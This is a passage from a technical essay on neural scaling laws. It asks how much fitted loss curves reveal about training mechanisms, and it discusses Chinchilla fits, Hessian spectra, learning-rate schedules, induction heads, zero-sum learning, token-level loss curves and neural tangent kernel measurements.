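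The ideal gas law is PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. A chemist who measures the pressure, volume and temperature of a dilute gas can calculate how many molecules it contains, but not whether they are helium or nitrogen, because the law has no terms for their mass or shape. Measuring the heat capacity can distinguish the two. Warming a mole of helium by one degree at constant volume takes about 12.5 joules, while a mole of nitrogen takes about 20.8 because its molecules also rotate.

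The same logic applies to any attempt to infer a mechanism from losses. A set of measured losses changes the odds between two mechanisms by the ratio

P(losses | mechanism 1) / P(losses | mechanism 2)

If both mechanisms predict the same curve to within the noise, this ratio is close to 1 and the odds barely change, however well the curve fits. The losses can still rule out a mechanism that predicts a different curve, such as an exponential decline. But the more kinds of network and data follow a law, the less we can learn from it about any one of them. Kaplan and colleagues note that power laws in model or data size also occur in random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and do not use gradient descent.

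### Two formulas for the same losses

In Hoffmann and colleagues' original fit, the data term is 410.7/D^0.28. Suppose that the true exponent is one third, as the softmax theory predicts, and that the data term is 1,296/D^(1/3). Suppose also that the irreducible loss is 0.050 nats higher, at 1.74 instead of 1.69. Leaving out the 1.69 nats and the size term, which the two versions share, the losses in nats are:

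| Training tokens | 410.7/D^0.28 | 0.050 + 1,296/D^(1/3) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 0.651 | 0.652 | −0.001 |
| 10¹¹ | 0.342 | 0.329 | 0.012 |
| 10¹² | 0.179 | 0.180 | 0.000 |
| 10¹³ | 0.094 | 0.110 | −0.016 |
| 10¹⁴ | 0.049 | 0.078 | −0.029 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.050 | −0.050 |

Between 10¹⁰ and 10¹² tokens, the gap between the formulas peaks at 0.013 nats, at about 6 × 10¹⁰ tokens. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that losses vary by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in random seed, so a single run at each scale could not distinguish the formulas.

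Averaging repeated runs would help. If 0.02 is the standard deviation, ten runs reduce the noise to about 0.006, enough to start detecting a gap of 0.013. However, adjusting the constants can also make formulas with different exponents give nearly the same loss. The formula 0.035 + 1,346/D^(1/3) stays within 0.017 nats of 410.7/D^0.28 from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁴ tokens. Much lower exponents can fit too. With an exponent of 0.19, the largest that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted from text, 64.2/D^0.19 − 0.169 stays within about 0.012 nats of 410.7/D^0.28 from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² tokens, and the irreducible loss would be 1.52.

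Three exponents with quite different explanations fit nearly the same losses because each is paired with a different irreducible loss. An independent measurement of the entropy of natural text, accurate to a few hundredths of a nat, would remove much of the freedom to choose the irreducible loss, but nobody has one.

### An inference about the Hessian

Kaplan and colleagues drew one conclusion about the internal organisation of training from a fit. Their formula for training curves had the same exponent, 0.76, for every model size, and it fitted best late in training, when the loss may be approximately a quadratic function of the weights. They argued that the exponent should therefore carry information about the Hessian's spectrum, and that the density of its eigenvalues must be roughly independent of model size.

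To see what the argument requires, consider a network near a minimum of the loss. Along each eigenvector of the Hessian, let λ be the eigenvalue, which measures curvature, and let e be the initial distance from the minimum. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies this distance by 1 − ηλ. With small steps whose learning rates add up to τ, the loss above the minimum is

L(τ) − L(min) = ½ · Σ λe² · exp(−2λτ)

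Suppose that for small λ the eigenvalue density is proportional to λ^q and e² is proportional to λ^r. The sum is then approximately an integral of λ^(1+q+r) · exp(−2λτ), which is proportional to τ^−(2+q+r). An exponent of 0.76 means q + r = −1.24.

The exponent therefore fixes only the sum of q and r. The density could be proportional to λ^−1.24 if the network starts equally far from the minimum in every direction, or to λ^−0.74 if e² is proportional to λ^−0.5. Equal exponents at all model sizes imply equal densities only if the starting distances also follow the same pattern at all sizes. The argument also assumes that the Hessian stays fixed while the loss falls, and that the optimiser behaves like plain gradient descent, although most of the runs used Adam. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that a quantitative version would require measuring the spectrum.

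In their softmax theory, Liu and colleagues instead attribute the shared exponent to the softmax and the cross-entropy loss, which models of every size have in common. In their account, the loss is c/β, where β is the spread of the logits and β³ grows in proportion to τ. The curvature of the loss along β is 2c/β³, which falls as 1/τ, so the Hessian keeps changing throughout the power-law stage. In their toy model, the quadratic approximation becomes accurate only when the network is very close to its target, at which point the loss falls exponentially.

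Direct measurements also show that the spectrum changes during training. Simon and colleagues describe experiments on image classifiers in which the largest eigenvalue rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. Above this value, 1 − ηλ is less than −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than before. The top of the spectrum thus depends on the learning rate. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, add that steep directions can appear and disappear during training and that eigenvalues differ greatly between layers. These findings mostly concern large eigenvalues, but the slow final part of a training curve depends on small ones.

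There is less evidence for language models. *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) tracked the Hessian while three pretrained models were trained further on narrower tasks. Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian indicate directions in which the loss curves downwards, which cannot happen at a minimum. In earlier work on small networks, these eigenvalues had gradually disappeared. In GPT-2 and BART, the largest negative eigenvalue shrank relative to the largest positive one, but the ratio stayed higher in RoBERTa.

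*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the spectrum of the loss Hessian for an OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, using short passages from Wikipedia, and found very large negative eigenvalues. The paper calls the result only indicative, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the model or on what data. A network is also not necessarily at a minimum of the loss on text unlike its training data.

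Testing the inference would require measuring the density of small eigenvalues in models of several sizes at matching stages of pretraining. *HessFormer* (2025) describes Hessian spectra as missing from research on scaling laws, which has concentrated on losses and the size of gradients. The training-curve fit gives little reason to believe that the density is independent of model size, though it may be.

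### Whole training curves

A final loss is one number per run, whereas a training curve has thousands of points and might distinguish better between mechanisms. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared the curves of models of different sizes, each trained for its compute-optimal length. They rescaled every curve so that compute and loss both equalled 1 at the end of training, and the rescaled curves all coincided.

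Chinchilla's formula already implies a simple version of this result. At the compute-optimal split, the size term and the data term of the final loss are in the ratio b to a. Suppose that after a fraction x of the run the data term is B/(xD)^b. Dividing the reducible loss at that point by its final value gives

(b + a · x^−b) / (a + b)

This expression contains neither N nor D. If a and b are both one third, the reducible loss an eighth of the way through a run is 1.5 times its final value for a model of any size. The shape of the curve depends only on the exponents, so any process with the same exponents would also make the curves coincide.

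The simple version ignores the learning-rate schedule, which Qiu and colleagues accounted for by modelling gradient noise. When the learning rate decayed, the rescaled curves of different models differed by less than the noise between random seeds. This held across several schedules, data sets and architectures, including transformers trained to predict text. Like the gas law, the common curve is little help in working out what any particular network is doing. Its failure is more useful, because the curves stopped coinciding when the experimenters adjusted the training settings badly as models grew. Lavie and colleagues note that developers can use this to catch problems early in a run.

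Other researchers have written the schedule into the scaling law itself. Tissue and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, fitted training curves with

L = L₀ + A/S₁^α − K · S₂

where S₁ is the sum of the learning rates so far and S₂ measures how much the learning rate has fallen. After fitting the constants to one or two curves, they could accurately predict the loss at any step under other schedules. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) uses different terms for the learning rate and also predicts whole curves from fewer than three runs. Fitting a law for final losses under a single schedule had taken more than ten.

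These laws estimate how much of the loss in the middle of a run is due to large steps, which cannot be inferred from final losses. But the formulas differ and both predict well, so their accuracy does not identify a cause. The theoretical explanation in *A Multi-Power Law* also assumes power laws in the loss landscape without explaining where they come from.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, offer a physical picture of the part that comes from step size. They compare the loss landscape to a river at the bottom of a steep valley. Training drifts slowly along the river, where the loss keeps falling, while bouncing rapidly between the sides. In their toy model, the loss is

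c(y) + ½ · a(y) · x²

where y is the position along the river, x is the distance from its middle, and a is the steepness of the sides. With a small learning rate η and gradient noise of standard deviation σ, stochastic gradient descent settles into fluctuations with a mean square of ησ²/(2a). On average they add this much to the loss:

½ · a · ησ²/(2a) = ησ²/4

The steepness cancels out. Similarly, in classical physics, the vibrating atoms in a warm solid have the same average energy whether the bonds between them are stiff or loose. The learning rate corresponds to temperature in this analogy.

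To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps, lowering the learning rate over the last 1,000 steps to a different final value, η, in each run. For the larger final values, the loss rose linearly with η, as predicted, and was close to 3.145 + 110η. A final rate of 0.0003 would thus add 0.033 nats. The loss was lowest at a final rate of about 0.00005 rather than zero, which they attribute to the learning rate dropping too fast for the fluctuations to settle.

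They calculated from the slope of the line and the measured gradient noise that the model has about five million steep directions, or 4% of its parameters. The straight line is good evidence that fluctuations raise the loss in proportion to the learning rate. The count is much less certain, because it assumes the landscape is a valley with the same noise in every steep direction. Even if that assumption were exactly right, the line could not be used to measure how steep the sides are, because the steepness cancels out.

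### Formulas that are too flexible or too rigid

Some losses do not follow a single power law. In *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula that looks like several straight segments joined by smooth bends on a log-log plot, and found that it extrapolated quite accurately. They also pointed out that with enough segments it can fit any smooth function of one variable, so a close fit is not evidence that each segment reflects a separate process. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) adds that extrapolations from such curves are inherently uncertain, and criticises methods that return only one best curve.

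A bend can also mislead people who fit a simpler formula. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares optimisers using a constant plus two power laws in compute:

L = E + A/C^p + B/C^q

The paper cites theoretical work by Paquette and colleagues in which even a simplified model of compute-optimal training needed a formula of this kind. Where the two power-law terms are equal, the slope of their sum on a log-log plot is the average of p and q. Someone who fitted a single power law to the reducible loss around that point would get an exponent that matches neither term, and might look for a mechanism to explain it.

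Barkeshli and colleagues think Chinchilla's formula has the opposite problem and is too rigid, because it imposes one data exponent on all model sizes. They fitted 80% of the recovered Chinchilla runs, predicted the rest, and repeated this for 20 random splits. A small neural network and kernel regression, which predicts each loss from those of similar runs, each had roughly half the squared error of Chinchilla's formula on the runs left out. The practical advice hardly changed, since the best model size for a compute budget C grew as C^0.48 according to the neural network and as C^0.51 according to the formula. One can therefore predict losses well and divide up a compute budget using a fit that has no exponents to explain.

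Leaving out the irreducible loss also makes a formula too rigid. Michaud and colleagues omitted it when they fitted the losses of Pythia models to test their theory of discrete skills. When Barkeshli and colleagues added this constant, the exponent for model size nearly doubled and the squared error fell almost tenfold. The theory's prediction for the sizes of token groups depends on this exponent, so the predicted slope would change from −1.08 to roughly −1.16. The new value is closer to the measured slope of −1.24, which shows that a theory's apparent success can depend on a choice made in fitting the curve.

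Lavie and colleagues conclude that scaling exponents are not necessarily universal and that the form of the laws may be an artefact of overly constrained fits. The evidence counts more against the two-variable formula than against power laws in general. Power laws usually fitted Barkeshli and colleagues' losses far better than exponential curves did.

### Predictions and experiments

Supporters of the rival theories can accept all this and still reply that a theory can predict an exponent before anyone fits the losses. Cagnetta and colleagues calculated their exponent from text statistics, and Liu and Gore derived an exponent of one third from the softmax. Either prediction could have failed badly, which makes this a better test than choosing a mechanism to suit an exponent already measured. The test's precision is still limited, because the measured exponent depends on the irreducible loss.

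Experiments are a stronger reply, because an experimenter can change a suspected cause and see whether the exponent changes. In their random-walk experiments, Barkeshli and colleagues built a graph of about the same size as the original, but with a power law in the number of links per node. The scaling was similar, though the power law in model size fitted somewhat worse. They also tested the original graph with some links made much more likely than others, without introducing a power law. The average exponents were 0.93 for model size and 0.74 for data, compared with 1.03 and 0.75 originally.

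Adding a power law to the data made no clear difference, at least for sequences in which each step depends only on the one before. It should have made one if the loss inherited its power law from the data. Language has much longer dependencies, and when the same team simplified real text, the exponent for model size changed. Both results come from losses alone and count against a simple version of one of the theories.

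Changes to the architecture could be just as informative. Liu and Gore predict that mixture-of-experts models and looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, will have different coefficients but the same exponents as ordinary transformers. They propose measuring the coefficients for training time, width and depth under controlled changes to the architecture or the data mixture. Liu and colleagues suggest a more drastic change, which is to have the model use a hierarchy of tokens instead of spreading its probability over the whole vocabulary at once. If the output softmax is the bottleneck, this could change the exponent. Softmaxes in attention can have the same effect, according to a later finding, so the experiment might have to change those too.

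Fits to losses from a single training recipe therefore cannot identify a mechanism, but this is not true of every experiment that measures loss. Experiments that measure loss are better at ruling out causes than at establishing them. For instance, if removing a softmax changed the exponent, the softmax would clearly matter, but the change might come from its effect on what the network learns rather than from slow growth of the logits.

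### Early and late exponents

Liu and Gore suggest that both theories could be right about different stages of training. Early on, a model spreads its probability over many tokens, the softmax is only weakly nonlinear, and the exponent depends on the data. Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 would apply at this stage. Later, the predictions become peaked and the loss falls with an exponent of one third. As evidence, they note that the lower exponents agree with the early training of language models and that later training follows a steeper power law.

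It is unclear what "early" means here, because Cagnetta and colleagues compared separate models trained on different amounts of text, while the softmax theory describes a single model as it trains. A model trained for a long time on a small data set may make very peaked predictions, even though it is at the small-data end of their curves.

The irreducible loss could also account for some of the difference. Cagnetta and colleagues measured slopes of the total loss. If the reducible loss falls with an exponent of one third, the slope of the total loss is one third of the reducible loss's share of the total, so it lies between 0.14 and 0.19 when that share is 42% to 57%. Studies could then report different exponents only because they treated the irreducible loss differently. But this would not explain why text statistics predicted the slopes so well.

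Experimenters could settle this by training the same network, with the same optimiser and schedule, on several kinds of artificial text. If a known model generates the text, that model's average loss on it is the irreducible loss, so there is no need to estimate that loss by fitting. The texts should have different predicted data exponents but similarly peaked next-token distributions. Every step should use new text, and the runs should continue long after the network's predictions have become peaked.

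If Liu and Gore are right, the exponents will differ at first and then all approach one third, whereas they will remain different if the data determine the exponent throughout training. The experiment should also include a text whose next-token distributions are nearly flat, because the softmax theory predicts that its exponent will not settle at one third. The proposed cause of the change in exponent is that predictions become peaked, but a bend in the loss curve could have other causes, so experimenters would need to save checkpoints and measure the logits as well as the loss.

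## What measurements inside training runs show

Researchers who follow networks from checkpoint to checkpoint have found sudden changes early in training, and Kaplan and colleagues' results may contain a trace of one. Their plot of the best loss for each compute budget has a "conspicuous lump" near 10⁻⁵ petaflop/s-days (about 9 × 10¹⁴ operations), where the best network changes from one layer to two. They excluded one-layer networks from their fits and reported that including them would have changed the constants only slightly. The exclusion was reasonable for a law meant to predict the loss of larger models, but it left unexplained what a second layer makes possible.

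### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which Kaplan and McCandlish later co-wrote, describes a circuit of two attention heads that continues a sequence that has already appeared in the text. The circuit needs a transformer with at least two layers. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with key vectors from earlier tokens, and copies information from the tokens whose keys match best.

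Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. When the network processes "Dursley", a head in an early layer copies information from the previous token, so the vector for "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, attends to "Dursley" because its key matches a token that followed an earlier "Mrs". The induction head then raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. It works even on random sequences of tokens, so it does not rely on a stored list of common pairs. A one-layer network can't build this circuit because it computes each key from a single token, without information about the token before it.

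Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. To measure how much a model gained from context, they compared its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. At first, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew to roughly 0.4 nats and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models did not form them and never gained much from context.

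The change also produced a bump in the training curve, the only stretch where the curve did not steadily flatten. Most new abilities affect too few tokens to be visible in the average loss, but this one was visible because text often repeats itself and a gain of 0.25 nats on later tokens is large. The scaling laws do not include the bump. Laws for the final loss cannot, because models pass it long before training ends, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula for training curves has a single smoothly falling term.

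### The evidence by model size

Forming at the same time does not prove that induction heads cause the gain from context. Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence separately for small models with only attention layers, small models that also have MLP layers (which process each token's vector separately), and large models:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
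| Induction heads account for some of the gain from context | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The causal evidence comes mostly from removing heads. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all of the gain from context. The experimenters did not repeat this on the large models because of the cost. In another experiment, they let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it, which made the first head of the circuit unnecessary. One-layer models then learned to use context, and two-layer models did so earlier than usual.

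Olsson and colleagues had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each large model (13 million to 13 billion parameters), with the step number doubling between checkpoints. One checkpoint fell at 2.15 billion tokens and, if the batch size stayed the same, the next at 4.3 billion. Only two or three checkpoints therefore cover the whole change, so the evidence that it is abrupt is much stronger for the small models, which had 200 checkpoints each.

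After the change, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about 0.4 nats in models of every size, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models still predicted all tokens better, but most of their advantage arose within the first ten tokens of a passage. A scaling law in N averages the loss over all positions, so it doesn't show where in the passage the advantage arises. Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the loss at different positions during training and found that a model learns short-range patterns before longer-range ones. This is direct evidence of the order of learning within one run, which Cagnetta and colleagues could not get by comparing separately trained models.

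### Induction heads and the lump

Olsson and colleagues consider it quite plausible that one-layer transformers follow different scaling laws, as the earlier study found, because they lack induction heads.

Kaplan and colleagues' formulas allow a rough check on the timing. At the compute where the lump occurs, they put the best model size at about 290,000 parameters, equivalent to two layers of width 110. With the study's usual batch size, this model would process about 2.5 billion tokens, the point where Olsson and colleagues' window begins. The match is encouraging, but Olsson and colleagues' small models were 768 wide, and networks of width 110 may form induction heads later or not at all. Confirming the explanation would require looking for the heads in networks this small.

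### Later work on induction heads

Two outside researchers published replications alongside the original paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. An exact previous-token pattern recovered 99% of the loss difference caused by removing the first head. For the second head, a simple induction rule recovered about 65%, and also matching two preceding tokens recovered another 10%, so the idealised version accounts for most, but not all, of the loss difference. Tom Lieberum of the University of Amsterdam found heads that behave like induction heads in the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

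Later studies used artificial tasks, in which the stages are easier to separate. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), transformers had to label an example by finding a matching one earlier in the context. The loss suddenly dropped to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer. By the end of training, cutting the direct path from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, although these heads had reduced the loss through that path earlier in training. Different parts of the network therefore reduced the loss at different stages of the same run.

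*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* studied networks trained on sequences in which each token depends on the previous one, with probabilities the network had to infer from context. The networks first gave every token the same probability, then learned to count single tokens, and finally switched quickly to counting pairs. The study found evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one. If this also happens in language models, the time at which a network learns a pattern depends partly on what it has already learned, as Minniti and colleagues' experiments with composite tasks suggested.

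### An early slowdown

The formation of induction heads also made some predictions worse. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, Olsson and colleagues found that the model became much better at completing a repeated "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, argue that conflicts between tokens explain a general slowdown early in training. They trained six models with 14 to 472 million parameters for 262,144 steps of about half a million tokens each. They also fitted the loss curves of two models from OLMo, an openly documented family. On a log-log plot, each training curve looked like two straight lines joined by a bend:

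| Model | Slope before bend | Step of bend | Loss at bend | Slope after bend | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.17 | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 78M | 0.21 | 5,900 | 3.38 | 0.020 | 3.15 |
| 472M | 0.23 | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.27 | 3,700 | 2.86 | 0.034 | 2.40 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.28 | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

At the bend in the loss curve, the slope became 13 times shallower in the smallest model and about 5 times shallower in OLMo-7B. Larger models reached a lower loss before the bend and improved faster after it. A scaling law for final loss combines these two benefits into one number.

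The first benefit was much larger in these runs. The 472-million-parameter model finished training with a loss 1.08 nats below that of the 14-million-parameter model, and 0.89 nats of this gap already existed at the bend. After 32 steps the gap was even wider, at 1.40 nats, because larger models started with larger gradients and improved faster. Most of the larger models' advantage therefore came from the beginning of training, which Kaplan and colleagues left out of their fits to training curves, as did Liu and Gore.

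Olsson and colleagues, by contrast, had found that after induction heads formed, their smaller models improved faster than their larger ones for the same proportional increase in training tokens. Differences in the training recipes or in the stretch of training examined might explain the disagreement.

### Gains and losses that cancel

To find out what happens at the bend, Mircea and colleagues measured the change in loss on each token between step t and step 2t. If Δᵢ is the change on token i, the degree of cancellation is

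D = 1 − |Σ Δᵢ| / Σ |Δᵢ|

If every token improves, D is 0. If one token improves by 1.0 nat and another gets worse by 0.9, the changes sum to 0.1 and their sizes sum to 1.9, so D is 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.95. The size of the change in average loss is M(1 − D), where M is the average size of the changes on individual tokens.

Around the bend, M fell from 0.75 to 0.5 nats, while D rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The improvement in average loss over a doubling of training therefore fell from about 0.375 to 0.025 nats. Smaller changes on individual tokens (lower M) account for a factor of 1.5 in this drop, and greater cancellation between them (higher D) accounts for a factor of 10. Mircea and colleagues call this cancellation zero-sum learning. The loss on individual tokens kept changing substantially after the average had nearly levelled off, which cannot be inferred from the training curve.

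Mircea and colleagues traced the cancellation to the gradients. Near the bend, the gradients of different tokens became strongly opposed, so a step that lowered the loss on some tokens raised it on others. After the bend, cancellation was weaker in larger models. They suggest that a network with more parameters has more directions in which the gradients agree.

The results are good evidence against the explanation that learning slows because the loss on every token stops changing, but weaker evidence that conflict causes the slowdown. D depends on the change in average loss, so it must approach 1 whenever the average levels off while individual losses keep fluctuating, even if the fluctuations are random. Gradients also cancel exactly at any minimum of the average loss, however the network got there. A better test would reduce the opposition between gradients during training and check whether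 the slowdown becomes milder. Mircea and colleagues propose reducing this opposition as a way to improve models without making them larger.

The bend and the formation of induction heads may be related. In the six models that Mircea and colleagues trained, the bend came after about 2.4 to 3.1 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. But an induction head produces a sudden improvement, while the bend is a slowdown in improvement. Measuring both in the same runs would show whether one regularly follows the other.

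### Loss curves of individual tokens

Two studies followed the losses of individual tokens to see how the average comes to follow a power law. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, code and mathematics. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss:

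loss(t) ≈ after + Δ · [1 − 1/(1 + e^(−λ(t − τ)))]

Here "after" is the level at which the loss settles, Δ is the size of the drop, λ sets how abrupt it is, and τ, the learning time, is the step at its midpoint. When the team grouped tokens by learning time and lined up their drops, the drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in timing. Many occurred early and progressively fewer occurred later, roughly following a power law.

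Wang and colleagues then replaced every token's drop with the same average shape, placed at that token's learning time. This reproduced the rate at which the average loss fell. The average is therefore smooth because it adds up many localised drops, as in the theory of discrete skills. They obtained similar results from 50 runs with training budgets of 1 to 35 billion tokens, where "learning time" means the amount of data at which a token's loss drops, and from 60 models with roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, where it means the model size at which the loss drops.

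The reconstruction describes the power law more than it explains it. If the loss on most tokens drops once, by a similar amount and over a short interval, the number of tokens whose loss is dropping at any time must be roughly proportional to the slope of the average loss, so when one follows a power law, the other does too. Why the learning times are distributed this way is still an open question.

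Loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times in three runs with different random seeds. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure of the text, rather than noise in the optimiser, determines when tokens are learned. The result rules out chance as the main cause, but the three runs shared the same architecture and optimiser. A bottleneck in the network, such as the slow growth of attention logits, could also delay learning of the same tokens in every run.

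They also used the learning times to choose training data. They used a reference model to estimate learning times for a billion candidate tokens, then ranked text samples by how many of their tokens dropped in loss between steps 2,000 and 3,800. When they resumed training from step 2,000 with more of the top-ranked samples, the validation loss fell 11% faster. The learning times therefore help identify what a model is ready to learn. However, a second method, which fitted power laws to the losses of whole samples, gave a similar speedup of about 12%, so the benefit does not depend on tokens having S-shaped curves.

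*Understanding Scaling Laws With Token-Level Analysis* reports the loss on each validation token at successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 models trained on several token budgets. The curves of individual tokens varied widely, were often noisy, and had no obvious shape in common. A substantial fraction roughly followed power laws, but the usual power law appeared only in averages over many tokens. The fit improved rapidly as more tokens were averaged.

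Both studies report that the average curve hides large differences between tokens, but they disagree about the shape of the individual curves. Wang and colleagues report that the individual curves share one S-shape and do not follow power laws, while the OLMo-2 study found many approximate power laws and no common shape. Noise may partly explain this disagreement, because an S-curve and a power law can both pass close to a few scattered points. Averaging removes much of this noise. If the loss on each token fluctuates independently by 1 nat, the average over 10,000 tokens fluctuates by only 0.01 nats.

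Losses also differ greatly between tokens within a single model. Michaud and colleagues found that near-zero losses were by far the most common in the Pythia models, and that larger models had a greater share of them.

### Similar exponents, opposite internal changes

The token studies break the loss into smaller parts. Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Scaling Curves*, instead measured a property of the network called the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′ and a network with one output f, it is the dot product of two gradients with respect to the weights:

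K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If K is large, a small training step on one input also changes the output for the other considerably. If it is zero, the step has no effect on the other input, to a first approximation. Calculating K for every pair of inputs gives a matrix, which the team summarised with two numbers. The trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, measures how strongly the outputs respond to training overall. The effective rank measures how many independent directions that response has. It is

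exp(−Σ λₖ ln λₖ)

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues divided by their sum. Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the effective rank is only about 1.2.

Nikolaou and colleagues trained networks on three standard sets of small images. In one series they made the network wider while keeping a small data set fixed, and in the other they gave a small network more data. The loss followed a power law with an exponent of about 0.5 in both series, but the kernels changed in different ways:

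| Measurement | Wider network | More data |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank at lowest test loss | Rises | Falls |
| Trace before training | Rises | Stays the same |
| Growth of trace as training loss falls | Stays the same | Gets faster |

Wider networks learned along more directions, while small networks trained on more data learned along fewer. The team's explanation is that a small network cannot represent everything in a large data set and does better by keeping only the most useful directions. In the widest networks, the effective rank levelled off or fell slightly as they approached the limit in which features no longer change during training.

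These differences did not appear in the loss curves, so the study supports the view that an exponent is not enough to identify a mechanism. The evidence is limited to simple networks and images, and to cases where either the data or the network is deliberately small. Bahri and colleagues had predicted an exponent of 1 for such cases. Nikolaou and colleagues could not reproduce it, and suspect that their own learning rates or initial weights were responsible.

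### What depends on context

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) tracks the internal representations of language models across public checkpoints. The method averages each token's internal vectors over its occurrences, which largely removes the influence of the surrounding text. Substituting these averages into the model gives an estimate of how well it could predict without context-specific computation.

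The study applied this to Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-12B and 44 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. With the averages substituted, the loss reached a similar level in all three models and stayed between 4.93 and 5.45 nats from 10 to 100 billion training tokens. Any further fall in the full models' loss over this period must therefore have come mainly from the use of context, which the averages leave out. A scaling law combines this improvement with the improvement that the averages capture.

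The beginning of this process is harder to see because OLMo-2's first public checkpoint is at 0.63 billion tokens, and by then Pythia's predictions had already begun to diverge from those based on averages. The evidence for the earliest stage therefore comes only from Pythia, for which the study plotted only ten checkpoints up to 100 billion tokens, compared with 29 for OLMo-2.

### Stages produced by the metric or the schedule

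Some apparent stages can come from the way researchers measure or train the network. For example, if a model must get ten tokens right and its chance on each one rises gradually from 80% to 95%, its chance of a fully correct answer jumps from 11% to 60%. Conversely, when several attention heads learn different circuits in parallel, overall accuracy can rise smoothly even though each circuit forms suddenly.

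A similar objection applies to the S-curves of Wang and colleagues, because fitting an S-curve to any falling curve gives a learning time, even if the fall is gradual. The evidence for abrupt learning is that the fitted drops are narrow. They describe the S-curve as a convenient way to find the main drop rather than an exact law. The learning-rate schedule is a less likely explanation for these drops, because the rate in the 300-billion-token run stayed constant after the warmup.

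The bend reported by Mircea and colleagues is more open to doubt, because a training curve that approaches a floor above zero always flattens on a log-log plot, and they set the irreducible loss to zero to make their fits stable. Kaplan and colleagues' formula for training curves includes such a floor. For a model with a billion parameters, its slope falls smoothly from 0.32 after 1,000 steps to 0.09 after 10,000 and 0.02 after 100,000. A smooth scaling fit can therefore reproduce much of the slowdown, but not a sharp bend. The bends that Mircea and colleagues fitted were sharpest in the smallest models and most gradual in the two OLMo models.

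The training schedule and the spacing of checkpoints also affected their measurements. OLMo-7B reached the bend later than OLMo-1B, which Mircea and colleagues attribute to its longer warmup (5,000 steps rather than 2,000). The fitted bend for OLMo-7B was at step 4,600, before its warmup ended. Cancellation appeared stronger when they compared checkpoints closer together, and it dropped abruptly when the interval between checkpoints became ten times longer. A value of D is therefore meaningful only for a stated interval, though D rose before the bend at several intervals.

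The case for a real internal change is strongest for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found the same sudden gain when they compared other token positions, and also in small models trained only on books. In the small models, the learning-rate warmup ended after 1.5 billion tokens, and the weight decay changed only at about 5 billion. Models trained on the same data set saw the same text in the same order, so a particular stretch of text could in principle have affected the timing. But the networks with mixed keys learned to use context earlier than the ordinary small models on the same training schedule, so the schedule alone cannot have determined the timing.

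## Whether models with the same loss are alike inside

Nearly every developer records the loss during training, but researchers have looked inside only a few networks as they trained, most of them small. If networks with the same loss were always in the same internal state, a scaling law for the loss would also indirectly predict that state. Researchers could study a small network at a loss of 2.5 nats and know the internal state of a much larger one when it passed the same loss.

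Models with the same loss can differ inside. Swapping two hidden neurons together with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions, and many different sets of predictions have the same average loss. Ordinary training could still give networks with the same loss similar predictions, abilities and responses to further training, whatever their size.

### Transfer and critical batch size

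Kaplan and colleagues trained models only on WebText2 and tested them on other kinds of text, including books and Wikipedia articles. The loss on these texts was higher than on WebText2 by a nearly constant amount. The researchers then compared fully trained models of various sizes with checkpoints of a single large model. Models and checkpoints with the same WebText2 loss had almost the same loss on the other texts, regardless of training time or number of layers.

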